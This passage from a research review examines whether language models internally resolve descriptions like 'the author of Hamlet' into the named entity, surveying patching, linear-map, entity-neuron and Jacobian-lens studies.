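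"Jennifer's instructor's teacher" spreads the computation over more tokens, but the "teacher" token can use the instructor's identity only in layers above the one where the model has identified the instructor. A masking experiment in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* is consistent with this. The prompts put the entity first and then the two relations, and blocking attention from the second relation's token to the first relation's token in the lower layers had almost no effect on accuracy.

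### "The author of *Hamlet* is"

The prompt "The author of *Hamlet* is" tests knowledge of a single fact, and the next word should be "William". The network could resolve the description at "*Hamlet*" and copy the result to "is". Or it could build an enriched representation of the play at "*Hamlet*" and extract the author only at "is". Both methods give the right completion, so a model that answers correctly may never have represented Shakespeare at the end of the description.

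Training also treats the two positions differently, because the author's name is the next word to predict at "is" but not at "*Hamlet*". *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026) describes the same mismatch in a model trained on synthetic facts, which learns to predict the next relation at the position where it has to compute the described entity. This mismatch is a reason not to assume that a lookup at "is" also happens at "*Hamlet*".

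Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, used activation patching to find out when the relation and the entity in such a prompt each begin to control the answer. The experiments covered four pretrained models of roughly three to eight billion parameters and eight kinds of prompt, including capitals, languages, plurals and chemical symbols. To test the relation, Agarwal took the final-token state from a prompt about the language of France and put it into "The capital of France is". The swap succeeded if the model answered "French". To test the entity, Agarwal took the state from a prompt about the capital of Japan, and the swap succeeded if the model answered "Tokyo".

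Agarwal tested every other layer and counted control as starting where the success rate exceeded 40% at two tested layers in a row.

| Model | Total layers | Relation controls the answer from layer | Entity controls the answer from layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 | 18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 10 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 | 32 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 |

The relation came first in every model at every threshold from 20% to 50%, but the size of the gap depended on the threshold. At 50% instead of 40%, the gap shrank to four layers in Llama-3.2-3B and six in Llama-3-8B and Phi-2.

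Information about the entity is present at the entity's own token from the early layers but reaches the final token only in the late layers. When Agarwal swapped the state at the entity's token, replacing "France" with "Japan", the answer changed in 90–100% of cases in the early and middle layers. Swapping the state at the final token in those layers changed it in about 2.4%. In the late layers, swapping the final token's state changed the answer in 88–97% of cases, while swapping the entity token's state changed it in 2–4%. Agarwal calls this delay deferred entity commitment.

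In a prompt like "The capital of France is", the entity's token is also the last token of a description, "the capital of France". As with *Don Quixote* and Cervantes, the transplanted state could lead to "Tokyo" even if it represents only Japan, so that output doesn't show that the original description resolves to Paris in the early layers.

In a more informative control, Agarwal puts the final-token state from a prompt about the language of *Japan* into "The capital of France is". At the most effective layer for each model, 79–86% of swaps produced the equivalent of "French", and at most 11% produced the equivalent of "Japanese". The transplanted state supplied the relation, and the upper layers must have retrieved the language from the rest of the France prompt, most likely from "France". The state at the end of "the capital of France" therefore still seems to give access to other facts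 about France. This supports half of the earlier requirement, that the describing entity survive, but does not show whether the state also represents Paris.

### Relations as linear maps

These experiments show where information goes, but not what calculation turns a play into its author. The simplest candidate is a linear map. For a fixed relation, one would multiply the entity's vector by a matrix W and add a vector b:

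e2 ≈ W·e1 + b

*Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 47 relations, mainly in the pretrained GPT-J. Here e1 is the hidden state at the last token of the entity's name, from a middle layer, and e2 is the last-layer state from which the model predicts the first token of the answer. Because e2 is not the state that the described entity's own name would produce, the map approximates how the model gets from *Hamlet* to predicting the word "William", which is not quite the same as resolving the description into a representation of Shakespeare.

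To estimate W, they ran the model on eight known facts, such as Miles Davis playing the trumpet. For each fact, they calculated the Jacobian, a table of how much each number in the output changes when each number in the input changes slightly. W is the average of these tables. For each fact, they also subtracted the Jacobian times the input from the output, and b is the average of the results. Because W underestimated how much the output changes, they multiplied it by a constant, 2.25 for GPT-J.

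In a toy version, each state has two numbers. The relation is "author of", and the two output numbers are the scores for "William" and "Christopher". The estimate uses two plays, Shakespeare's *Macbeth* and Marlowe's *Edward II*, and leaves out the extra constant.

| | *Macbeth* | *Edward II* | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input state | (1, 3) | (3, 1) | |
| Output scores | (4, 1) | (1.4, 4) | |
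| Jacobian, row by row | (0, 1.2), (0.8, 0) | (0, 0.8), (1.2, 0) | W = (0, 1), (1, 0) |
| Output minus Jacobian × input | (0.4, 0.2) | (0.6, 0.4) | b = (0.5, 0.3) |

W swaps the two numbers, and b then adds 0.5 to the first and 0.3 to the second. If *Hamlet* has the state (1.5, 2.5), the map gives (2.5 + 0.5, 1.5 + 0.3) = (3.0, 1.8), and "William" scores higher. If *Doctor Faustus* has the state (2.5, 1), the map gives (1.5, 2.8), and "Christopher" scores higher. Estimating W and b did not involve either play.

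The map can also be inverted to find what change in the input would produce a given change in the output. To make the model attribute *Hamlet* to Marlowe, the output has to change by (−1.5, 1.0), from the scores for *Hamlet* to those for *Doctor Faustus*. Applying the inverse of W gives an input change of (1.0, −1.5). Adding that to the state for *Hamlet*, (1.5, 2.5), gives (2.5, 1), which is the state for *Doctor Faustus*.

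Hernandez and colleagues made edits of this kind in GPT-J, for example to make the model answer that Miles Davis played the guitar. The edits produced the intended answer 81% of the time on average across relations, with the layer and other settings tuned for each relation. The linear map therefore captures something the model uses.

For almost half of the relations, the map predicted the same first token as the full model more than 60% of the time. It agreed with the model about 84% of the time for a country's capital and 78% for an athlete's sport, but only 41–46% for a person's occupation. For a company's chief executive, no linear method that Hernandez and colleagues tried agreed with the model more than 6% of the time, even though GPT-J named the right executive for 69 companies. Agreement tended to be lowest for relations whose answers are names of people or companies. The researchers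 suggest that there may be too many possible answers for the model to encode them linearly at a single layer.

They didn't test "author of", but its answers are also people's names, so a linear map may well fail for it. How often the facts appear in training text also matters. Linear maps work well for grammatical relations. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) found that in GPT-J and Llama-7b, the matrix W alone did nearly as well on these relations as W and the bias b together.

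The maps worked about as well on states from prompts that contained only the entity's name, so the network can make these facts available before the relation appears. It has to do this for "*Hamlet*'s author", where the name comes first. For the sports relation, the map worked from layer 7 to layer 17 and then deteriorated sharply, but it kept improving when the answer came straight after the athlete's name. Hernandez and colleagues think that the later layers discard information about the entity in favour of predicting the next word. If so, the middle layers are the best place to look for a representation of Shakespeare at the end of a description of him.

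### An entity's vector as a stack of answers

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues prove in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) that a very small network can combine an entity with a relation if the entity's vector already contains the answers. Every entity has a code, which is a list of +1s and −1s. The vector for *Hamlet* lists one code for each relation, first its author's, then its setting's, and so on. The vector for a relation contains only zeros and the relation's number. Attention adds the two vectors, and an MLP keeps the code that the number identifies and removes the rest.

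The MLP does this by giving every block a penalty of twice the distance between the block's number and the relation's number. It then applies the following formula to each entry c of the block, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero:

ReLU(c − penalty) − ReLU(−c − penalty)

If the block matches the relation, the penalty is 0 and the formula returns c. Otherwise the penalty is at least 2, and since c is either +1 or −1, both terms are zero and the block becomes zero.

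Suppose there are two relations, "author" (number 1) and "setting" (number 2), and that Shakespeare's code is (1, −1) and Denmark's is (−1, −1). The vector for *Hamlet* is (1, −1, −1, −1, 0), and the vector for "author" is (0, 0, 0, 0, 1). Their sum is (1, −1, −1, −1, 1). The author block has a penalty of 0 and stays (1, −1). The setting block has a penalty of 2 and becomes (0, 0), which leaves only Shakespeare's code.

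Ravfogel and colleagues put the entity before the relation, as in "*Hamlet*'s author", but the sum would be the same in either order. With N entities and R relations, the construction needs vectors of 6R log₂N + 1 numbers. For 4,096 entities and eight relations, that is 577 numbers, and doubling the number of entities adds 48.

The proof shows that such a network exists, but not that training finds it, so Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer models from scratch on random facts about 4,096 entities. When the entity vectors were large enough, a linear readout for each relation could recover the answers from them almost perfectly. The researchers then froze the rest of the network and wrote new facts into the entity vectors. The frozen MLP answered many questions about those facts, so it had learned to select an answer from the entity vector and not merely to recall particular answers.

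A model whose vectors were too small, with 48 numbers each for 16 relations, was right 59% of the time. Of its errors, 84% were correct answers to a different question about the same entity, compared with 0.37% expected from random guessing. The equivalent for *Hamlet* would be naming Denmark, the play's setting, as its author.

The evidence from pretrained models is weaker. In five models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the output vector for the answer's first token from the hidden state at the entity's name. They scored each answer as one divided by its rank, so first place counts as 1 and second place as 0.5. At the best layers, the average was 0.69 for facts about people and 0.44 for facts about films. The film facts are the closest available case to authorship because they include directors and screenwriters, but they also include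 easier facts, such as the original language. For people, the score was already 0.44 before the first layer, perhaps because a name's spelling often hints at a country or a language. The probes show that the answers can be decoded from the hidden states, but they don't show that the models select them the way the small networks do.

Even when selection works, the resulting representation may not support another lookup. In the construction, the output for "*Hamlet*'s author" is only Shakespeare's code, while his birthplace is in his own vector's stack of answers. If the model writes out "Shakespeare", it gets access to this stack when it processes the word as input. To answer silently, it could use a much wider MLP as a lookup table, with a width proportional to the number of facts. Alternatively, the vector for *Hamlet* could store an answer for every pair of relations, including "author's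 birthplace", which would take 64 blocks instead of eight. Something similar might explain why an author can be decodable from a description in a real model but unusable for the second hop.

### Two entities in one state

The last token of "the author of *Hamlet*" has to represent both a play and a person. A single position can hold more than one entity, as *Slot Machines* (2026) showed in the pretrained Qwen3-32B, using prompts that described eight characters whose traits the model had to infer. But the information about those characters came from the prompt, whereas resolving a description requires the model to add an entity that it recalls from training.

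Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, observed this process in looped transformers they trained from scratch on invented biographies. A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times, which makes it convenient to track how a representation develops between passes. They examined the hidden state just before the model had to write a fact, such as somebody's employer. They measured how much of the variation between states depended on which person the text was about and how much on the correct answer, after subtracting what random groupings would give.

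The person accounted for 81–83% of the variation after the first pass and 66–76% after the last. The answer's share rose to 15–17% in models that had learned about 20,000 people, and to 5% in models that had learned about 100,000. The answer thus develops in a state that still mainly represents the person. For people who weren't in the training data, the person's share was nearly the same but the answer's share stayed around zero, as one would expect if the answer comes from memory.

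Massoli and colleagues found a similar overlap in longer chains, using a model that another group had trained from scratch on 200 entities and 10 relations. The prompt gives a starting entity and a series of relations, and the model has to work out the entities in between. During the transition from the fourth of these entities to the fifth, the score for the fourth rose from 0.05 to 0.63 and then fell to 0.42, while the score for the fifth rose from almost zero to 0.40. But they calculated these scores from the joined states of two relation tokens, so each entity may have been represented mostly at its own position. The overlap also depends on training. Earlier entities remained decodable after later ones appeared in this model, which always made six passes during training, but they faded in a second model trained with a varying number of passes.

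Massoli and colleagues also tested whether the six-pass model uses these representations. At the token of the relation that leads to an entity, they replaced only the part of the hidden state that their probes used to tell entities apart (199 of 768 dimensions). They took the replacement from a chain that had reached a different entity but had the same relations left to follow. When they did this at the start of any pass from the second to the fifth, the final answer switched to the other chain's answer in 79–97% of cases. Replacing a random part of the same size caused this switch in 10–21% of cases.

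They then used chains that reached the same entity through different relations, just as "the author of *Hamlet*" and "the husband of Anne Hathaway" both lead to Shakespeare. The answer stayed the same in more than 99.5% of cases, and in at least 98.3% when they replaced the entire state. In this small model, two descriptions of the same entity are almost interchangeable in later computation. The experiment didn't compare either description with the entity's name.

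## Whether a description activates the same features as the name

In Shi's experiment, Qwen2.5-7B answered more questions about authors when given the hidden state for an author's name than when given the hidden state for a description of that author. This may be because the description activated only some of the features that the name activates. Researchers know more about what names activate than about what descriptions activate.

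### Entity cells

For some well-known entities, a single neuron seems to provide much of the model's access to facts about the entity. A neuron here is one unit of an MLP layer. It responds to a particular pattern in the hidden state and adds a fixed vector to that state in proportion to its response. Yona and colleagues looked for entity cells, neurons that respond to one entity and whose vector gives access to facts about it. The idea comes from the "grandmother cell" of neuroscience, a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother.

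To find the cell for Donald Trump, they ran prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" and recorded how strongly each neuron responded at the last token of the name. Some neurons respond strongly to everything, so they standardized each activation a, using the neuron's mean μ and standard deviation σ over 399 general prompts:

z = (a − μ) / σ

They then gave each neuron a stability score, calculated over the prompts about the entity:

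S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

A neuron with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 50. A neuron with a higher mean of 12 but a standard deviation of 8 scores only 18, because it responds to some prompts about Trump much more than to others. The neuron with the highest score in the network is the candidate cell.

Qwen2.5-7B has over half a million of these neurons, and Yona and colleagues used only two prompts per entity, so some neurons would look stable by chance. It matters more how the model's answers change when someone alters a neuron's activation.

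The search covered 200 popular people, places, films and other entities. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the top cells were in layers 0–5 of 28, although the search covered every layer. Each cell was then suppressed by multiplying its activation by a negative number. With Barack Obama's cell at −3 times its usual activation, the model's recall of facts about Obama fell from 1 to 0.12, on a scale anchored by its performance on unknown names. Its recall of facts about Trump fell only to 0.996. For 131 of the 200 entities, suppressing the cell substantially reduced recall of facts about that entity without disrupting the model generally.

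Yona and colleagues also ran the opposite test, activating a cell in place of the name. They replaced the name in a question with a placeholder, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", set the state at "X" to an average over many entities, and then activated one entity's cell. They counted a success if a correct answer's first token was among the model's five most likely next tokens. On 109 questions that the model answered correctly given the name, activating the right cell succeeded 63.3% of the time. Activating another entity's cell succeeded 1.8% of the time, as did using the average state alone. The 63.3% is somewhat inflated because they tried nine activation strengths for each entity and kept the best.

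The results were much weaker in other model families. Each row below starts from the same 200 entities.

| Model | Cells that passed the suppression test | Entities that also passed the activation test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

Even in OLMo-7B, the best of the other models, suppressing an entity cell also damaged recall for the control entity. Entity cells may be specific to how Qwen models organize knowledge, or other models may spread the same function over several neurons, which a search for single neurons would miss.

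In Qwen2.5-7B, most misspellings and rephrasings of "Barack Obama" led to the same cell, as did "FBI" and its full form, and "Paris" in several scripts. In the four other model families, variant forms led to the same top neuron only 30–50% of the time. Yona and colleagues take the Qwen result as a sign that the cells stand for the entity rather than a string of letters. But they report no test on descriptions such as "the 44th president of the United States", so it is unknown whether a description activates the described entity's cell.

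There is reason to doubt that a description usually activates the same features as the name. T. S. Eliot's cell is in layer 1, so "the author of *The Waste Land*" could activate it only if the model had identified Eliot by then. Yao, Fang and colleagues found that the described entity first became decodable in Qwen2.5-7B at about layer 4 or 5 on average. Those layers can't activate a cell in layer 1, so they or later layers would have to supply whatever the cell would have added.

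The search method also doesn't help find neurons for described entities, even though its prompts look like descriptions. "The founder of Oasis" describes a person, but the stability score is higher for neurons whose activation stays the same when "founder" changes to "location" or "history". The method therefore finds a neuron for Oasis, the entity named in the prompt, and would miss one that responded to the founder.

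Some of the cells also seem to respond to the last word of a name. "Helen of Troy" and "Troy" have the same top neuron, even though one is a woman and the other is a city. So do "Atlético de Madrid" and "Madrid", and "Empire of Japan" and "Japan". "The author of *Hamlet*" has the same form as "Helen of Troy", with the identifying work or place at the end, so it might activate a cell for the play and none for the playwright.

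### Different names for one entity

A broader approach is to test whether the hidden states for different mentions of one entity are similar, rather than looking at single neurons. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) did this for five models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3 8B, in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*. They gave the model each sentence twice in a row and took the hidden state at the end of the mention in the second copy. The model has already read the whole sentence once by then, so words that come after the mention can affect the state.

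They compressed the states to the 20 dimensions that best separated the entities, then drew a cluster around each entity's average state. They scored each cluster on how well it included mentions of its entity and excluded mentions of others, with 1 being a perfect score.

When an entity's names varied, the models scored between 0.66 and 0.8 overall, well above baselines that used only the words of the mention. Llama-2 7B's score rose from 0.3 before the first layer to 0.81 at layer 8 of 32, then declined. Sakata and colleagues suspect that the later layers shift toward predicting the next word. The models scored slightly higher, at 0.8–0.9, when one name could refer to several entities. Mentions of Georgia the country and Georgia the US state were mixed together before the first layer but had separated by layer 8.

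All of these mentions were names. The cases closest to a description were pairs of names with little spelling in common, and these had lower scores. Llama-2 7B scored only 0.5 for the basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as Taugrés. "The author of *Hamlet*" has even less spelling in common with "Shakespeare", which suggests the match would be worse still, although a description also contains information that a nickname doesn't.

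The choice of 20 dimensions matters because Llama-2 7B has 4,096, and two states could agree closely in the 20 that identify the entity while differing in most of the others. That would be a good outcome for a name and a description, which should match only in part.

### Comparing a description's state with the name's

*Before the Word* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) compared descriptions with names directly, though for common nouns and not for people or places. The experiment used 200 objects and three small models: Qwen2-0.5B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Phi-3-mini. One prompt described an object without naming it and ended with "This object is called". A second prompt left out the description and contained only "This object is called" followed by the name. The experiment compared the hidden state at "called" in the first prompt with the hidden state at the end of the name in the second.

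The right name was ranked against ten others by how similar its state was to the description's. The other names were similarly familiar to the model and had similar token counts. The right name scored 1 if it ranked first, 1/2 if it ranked second, and so on. Random guessing would average 0.27. At the best layer, the scores were 0.76 for Qwen2-0.5B, 0.90 for SmolLM2-1.7B and 0.91 for Phi-3-mini. Averaged over the middle layers (40–75% of the way through), they were 0.41, 0.53 and 0.65.

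These scores are high, and the model's preparation to say the word doesn't explain them, because removing the directions most closely tied to the name's spelling hardly changed them. However, the ten competing names were random nouns that didn't necessarily refer to similar objects, so representing a kitchen tool may be enough for the state to beat them.

For a more demanding comparison in the same paper, Cárdenas Piepereit ran a patching experiment, inserting the state at "called" into a prompt with no useful description and measuring how much more likely the right name became. Inserted halfway through the network, the state made the name only 6–16% more likely than a state from another object's description did, and no more likely than a state from a similar object's description did. Inserted three quarters of the way through, it made the name about 100 times more likely than a state from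 another object's description did in Qwen2-0.5B, and about 300 times more likely in SmolLM2-1.7B. Compared with a state from a similar object's description, it made the name about twice as likely in both models and about 70 times as likely in Phi-3-mini.

When Cárdenas Piepereit instead copied the states of all the description's tokens halfway through, the effect was immediately large. Most of the information was probably still at the description's tokens and reached "called" later, much as Agarwal found for countries and their capitals. But copying all these states is close to giving the model the description, so the result doesn't show that the model had already identified the object.

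Similarity is also more likely to appear at "called", because the next word is the name, as it was after "was written by" in Shi's experiment. The study is the closest available comparison between a description and a name, but it measures their similarity at a point where training makes them more alike.

### The state containing Dallas

The best-known evidence on features comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Zahedi, Zhu and Wu later used the same prompt. Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement for the model's MLP layers, built from features that are each active on relatively few inputs, and traced which features contributed to which. They labelled the features by looking at the other texts that activated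 them.

Features for Dallas activated a group of features that respond to Texas-related concepts in other contexts. These combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The Dallas features also contributed to "Austin" more directly, without going through the Texas features, so the model used both routes at once.

The researchers then suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". With features for Georgia, it answered "Atlanta". Features for places that weren't US states also worked, such as those for the Byzantine Empire, which gave "Constantinople", but some had to be activated more strongly.

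The substituted features came from other descriptions. For example, the California features came from the same prompt with "Dallas" replaced by "Oakland". The experiment therefore shows that later layers can use the features activated by one description in place of those activated by another. It connects descriptions with names only through the features' labels. The features labeled as Texas also respond to other texts about Texas, many of which name the state. A more direct test would be to take the California features from a prompt containing the word "California" and check whether they work equally well.

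### The Jacobian lens

A newer tool, Anthropic's Jacobian lens (J-lens), starts from the name by giving every token in the vocabulary its own direction in the hidden state at each layer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduces it to correct a weakness of the logit lens, which treats a middle layer as if it used the same format as the last one.

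The correction is a matrix for each layer. Like the linear maps of Hernandez and colleagues, it is an average of Jacobians, but it covers all text instead of a single relation. Each Jacobian here records how small changes to the hidden state h after layer ℓ at position t affect the final layer, at position t or at some later position t′. The J-lens averages them over positions and over a thousand passages of ordinary text:

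J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for all t′ ≥ t

To read a hidden state, the lens applies this matrix and then the model's usual output step:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

Apart from J_ℓ, this is the same as the logit lens. It uses the same rescaling step, norm, and the same matrix, W_U, arranged here with one row per token.

Each row of W_U J_ℓ is the J-lens vector for one token. The vector for "spider" is the direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to say "spider" now or later. Including later words is important for descriptions because the name may appear a few words on, even if it isn't the next word.

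On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The lens's readings of this model make sense from about 38% to about 92% of the way through the network. Earlier readings are mostly noise, and later ones turn into predictions of the next word. The entity cells of Qwen2.5-7B are in the first fifth of its layers, so the lens can't show whether a description activates anything like them.

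### Exchanging one word's vector for another's

To test whether the model uses "spider" to get to "8", Gurnee and colleagues exchanged it for "ant". The exchange first works out how much of each vector the hidden state contains. If it contains 4 units of the "spider" vector and 1 unit of the "ant" vector, the patched state contains 1 of "spider" and 4 of "ant", and everything else stays as it was. In symbols, if V holds the two vectors and c the two amounts,

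patched h = h + V(swapped c − c)

They made this change at every token position across the middle layers, and the model answered "6".

The researchers repeated the experiment on 50 two-hop prompts, choosing each replacement at random from the same category as the original. The answer that fitted the replacement became the model's top choice 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5, and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Because they changed every position at once, these figures don't show whether the model represented the entity at the end of the description or later in the prompt.

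The exchange is better evidence than the Dallas experiment of a match between descriptions and names, because the J-lens vector for "spider" comes from the word itself rather than from a description. It is computed from the average effect of hidden states on the model's output of the word "spider" over a thousand passages, which were not chosen for mentioning spiders or webs. If "the animal that spins webs" activates this vector, and the number of legs the model gives depends on it, then the description has activated a feature tied to the name and later layers have used that feature.

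However, the vector represents the name as something the model might say, and the model could represent "spider" differently when it reads the word in a prompt. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues used prompts that contained the name, such as "the capital of France is" and "most people in France speak", and swapped the vector for "France" with that of another country, such as China. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the answer changed to match the new word in 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. The swap worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. Failures were concentrated in cases where the original word's vector had been only weakly active.

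J-lens vectors can control the answer both when a model reads a name and when it has to work out the entity. The two experiments used different questions, so comparing their success rates doesn't show whether a description activates the vector as strongly as the name does.

Gurnee and colleagues also measured how much of an entity's representation the J-lens vectors make up. For 90 two-hop prompts, they built a vector for the unspoken entity without using the lens. They averaged the hidden states from several prompts that implied the same entity through different clues and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all entities. A combination of 25 J-lens vectors accounted for only about 10–15% of the variance in this vector. Swapping just that part for another entity's changed the answer in 61% of cases, about as often as swapping the original J-lens vectors (60%).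 Swapping the much larger remainder changed the answer in 28% of cases, and in only 6% when the researchers kept the J-lens part from changing in response.

They found a similar division in vectors that came from names. For prompts of the form "Tell me about [concept]", 16 J-lens vectors accounted for 6–7% of the variance. In a task where the model thinks of an item and then names it, swapping this part for another item's put that other item among the model's top five words 59% of the time, compared with 5% when the rest was swapped.

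A small part tied to words thus has most of the effect in both cases, and it is where a description and a name are most likely to match. The experiments don't show whether the much larger remainder is also similar. It could contain whatever distinguishes a spider named in the text from one the model had to infer.

A model may also be able to retrieve facts from a name in ways that it can't from a description. When the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position over the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-hop questions fell to almost zero, but accuracy on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge was essentially unaffected. If a model can look up some facts about a named entity without these vectors, a description could activate the same J-lens vectors as the name and still fail to support those lookups. The contrast is imperfect because removing the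 vectors also hurt performance on ordinary trivia questions.

### Entities with longer names

The J-lens has one vector per token, which is a serious limitation for people and books. Most authors' names are several tokens long. For "blackmail", the lens shows the fragments "black" and "ext", and the reader has to guess the rest.

Gurnee and colleagues' main remedy, the template lens, works for any word on a list prepared in advance. To build a word's template, they had Claude write short passages that stop just before the word would appear, averaged the hidden states at the ends of these passages, and compared the result with the average for other words. In one test, the prompt asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker*, and the model answered "Russian". When they swapped the Tchaikovsky template for the Beethoven one, the answer became "German". The reverse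 swap also worked on a prompt about Beethoven. Swapping the J-lens vectors for the first fragments of the two names didn't work.

On a larger set of two-hop prompts, the J-lens found the unspoken entity much less often when the entity's name was longer, while the template lens did about equally well for names of one to four tokens. Exchanges showed the same pattern.

This is the paper's closest example to "the author of *Hamlet*", but the template is weaker evidence of a match with the name than a J-lens vector would be. The template comes from passages that imply "Tchaikovsky" without containing the word, and some of these may well describe him. If so, showing that another description activates the template partly compares descriptions with each other, as in the Dallas experiment. The template lens also sometimes gives the final answer early, which makes it harder to distinguish the composer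 from his nationality.

### Criticism of the lens

In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical analysis to describe the J-lens as an expectation over the model's future output, consisting mainly of a few concepts likely to come up soon. On this reading, "Shakespeare" could appear in the lens after "the author of *Hamlet*" because texts that use the phrase often name him shortly afterwards. A readout alone can't rule this out. Exchanging the vectors is a better test, because an expectation that the name will come up later wouldn't by itself determine which birthplace the model gives.

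Anthropic also asked an outside researcher for a public assessment. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* accepts the main claims, and its author and two students reproduced many of the findings in an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. The two-hop results were an exception, because swapping the vector for the unspoken entity had some effect, but swapping the vector for the final answer always worked better.

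The reviewer explains why this matters with the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". The model might have a general direction for French things, which champagne activates, and add it to a direction for capital cities to get "Paris", instead of identifying France and then looking up its capital. The vectors for "France" and "Paris" would then both contain the French direction, and swapping "France" for "China" would change the answer by altering the direction that leads to "Paris". In that case, the description would have activated something related to the name without identifying the country.

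Gurnee and colleagues tested a version of this explanation in Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the vector for the entity worked only because it contained some of the answer, swapping it should take effect at the same depth as swapping the answer, but it took effect about 17% earlier. The reviewer finds this persuasive for Claude and suspects that the questions for Qwen 3.6 27B were too easy, with too many pairs like France and Paris. That is plausible, but until someone repeats the test on harder questions, the evidence for a separate step through the entity is good for Claude and weak for Qwen.

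The review also warns that averaging over ordinary text only approximates each concept's direction, and that errors in the direction matter more when a researcher changes the hidden state than when they only read it. Some exchanges may therefore have failed because the vector was inaccurate, even though the model resolved the description. The 54–70% success rates support the existence of shared features better than they measure how often descriptions activate them.

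### When a name and a description are not interchangeable

A perfect match between the features for a name and a description would also cause problems, because a model needs to treat the two alike in most sentences but differently in referentially opaque ones, such as Russell's example that George IV wished to know whether Scott was the author of *Waverley*.

In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) asked whether models represent this difference. They started with an artificial language of logical formulas that was "strongly transparent", meaning that every expression has the same value wherever it appears. They trained a model like GPT-2 on pairs of equivalent formulas, then used a probe to judge from its hidden states whether two new formulas were equivalent. The probe was right 98.8% of the time. When they changed the language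 so that a symbol's value could depend on its context, accuracy fell to 79.9%. A model similar to BERT, which learns by filling in missing words, could work out the values of 95.4% of formulas in the transparent language but did no better than chance in the altered one.

English resembles the altered language, because an opaque context changes what a name or description contributes to the sentence. Wu and colleagues used probes and measures of sentence similarity to test whether the largest GPT-2 and BERT models represented referential opacity, and found little sign that they did. Both models date from 2018–19, so the result is weak evidence about what current models can do, but it shows that a model can learn fluent English without keeping track of when a name may replace a description.

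If the state at the end of "the author of *Hamlet*" were an exact copy of the one for "Shakespeare", later tokens could still attend to "author", but any layer that relied on the phrase-final state would treat the two expressions as the same. The model could then wrongly complete "If Christopher Marlowe had written *Hamlet*, the author of *Hamlet* would have been born in" with "Stratford-upon-Avon", Shakespeare's birthplace, instead of "Canterbury", Marlowe's. "Stratford-upon-Avon" would be correct if "Shakespeare" replaced "the author of *Hamlet*" in that sentence. In a hypothetical situation, a name keeps referring to the same person, while a description can refer to whoever fits it there, a contrast made famous by the philosopher Saul Kripke.

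The same problem comes up in more ordinary text when a description refers to different people at different times. "The president of the United States" refers to Barack Obama in a news article from 2012 and to Donald Trump in one from 2026. A model needs to connect the phrase with the right man in each article and still represent the office separately, because the next sentence may be about his successor.

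## When the entity is missing, incomplete or too late

A model can correctly answer who wrote *Hamlet* and where Shakespeare was born, and still give the wrong birthplace for the author of *Hamlet*. The description may have produced no representation of Shakespeare, or only a partial one, or it may have produced a good one too late for the remaining layers to use it. Researchers try to tell these failures apart by changing the hidden state at the end of the description and checking whether the answer improves.

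### Inserting the name's hidden state

The most direct repair is to give the description the hidden state that the name would have produced. Shi tried this on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, without any extra training. For a question about the head of state of the country that a person is a citizen of, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on "This is about Japan" and save the hidden state at "Japan" after one layer, say layer 6.
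2. Run the model on the question, which describes Japan without naming it.
3. After layer 6, replace the hidden state at the last token of the description with the saved one.
4. Let the remaining layers run and read off the answer.

The sentence about Japan contains no question about a particular fact, so the saved state can help only by supplying what the model normally makes available when it reads the name. Shi repeated the test at every layer, on 200 questions for each Qwen model and 120 for Llama.

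| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers with the description alone | 6% | 3% | 4% |
| With the name's state inserted at the best layer | 20% | 26% | 20% |
| With the name written in the prompt | 34% | 33% | 22% |
| Layers where insertion works about equally well | 2–10 | 0–10 | 6–12 |

Changing one hidden state thus had 60–90% of the effect of writing the name. The words of the description were still in the prompt, which may explain part of the remaining gap. Most names also span several tokens, and the insertion changed only one.

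Descriptions work better than these figures suggest. Shi did not limit the test to questions whose second fact the model knew, which is one reason why even the name gave only 22–34%. Insertion also combines two effects. It supplies the missing fact when the model has never learned a person's citizenship and so can't resolve the description, and it improves an existing but inadequate representation when the model has learned that fact.

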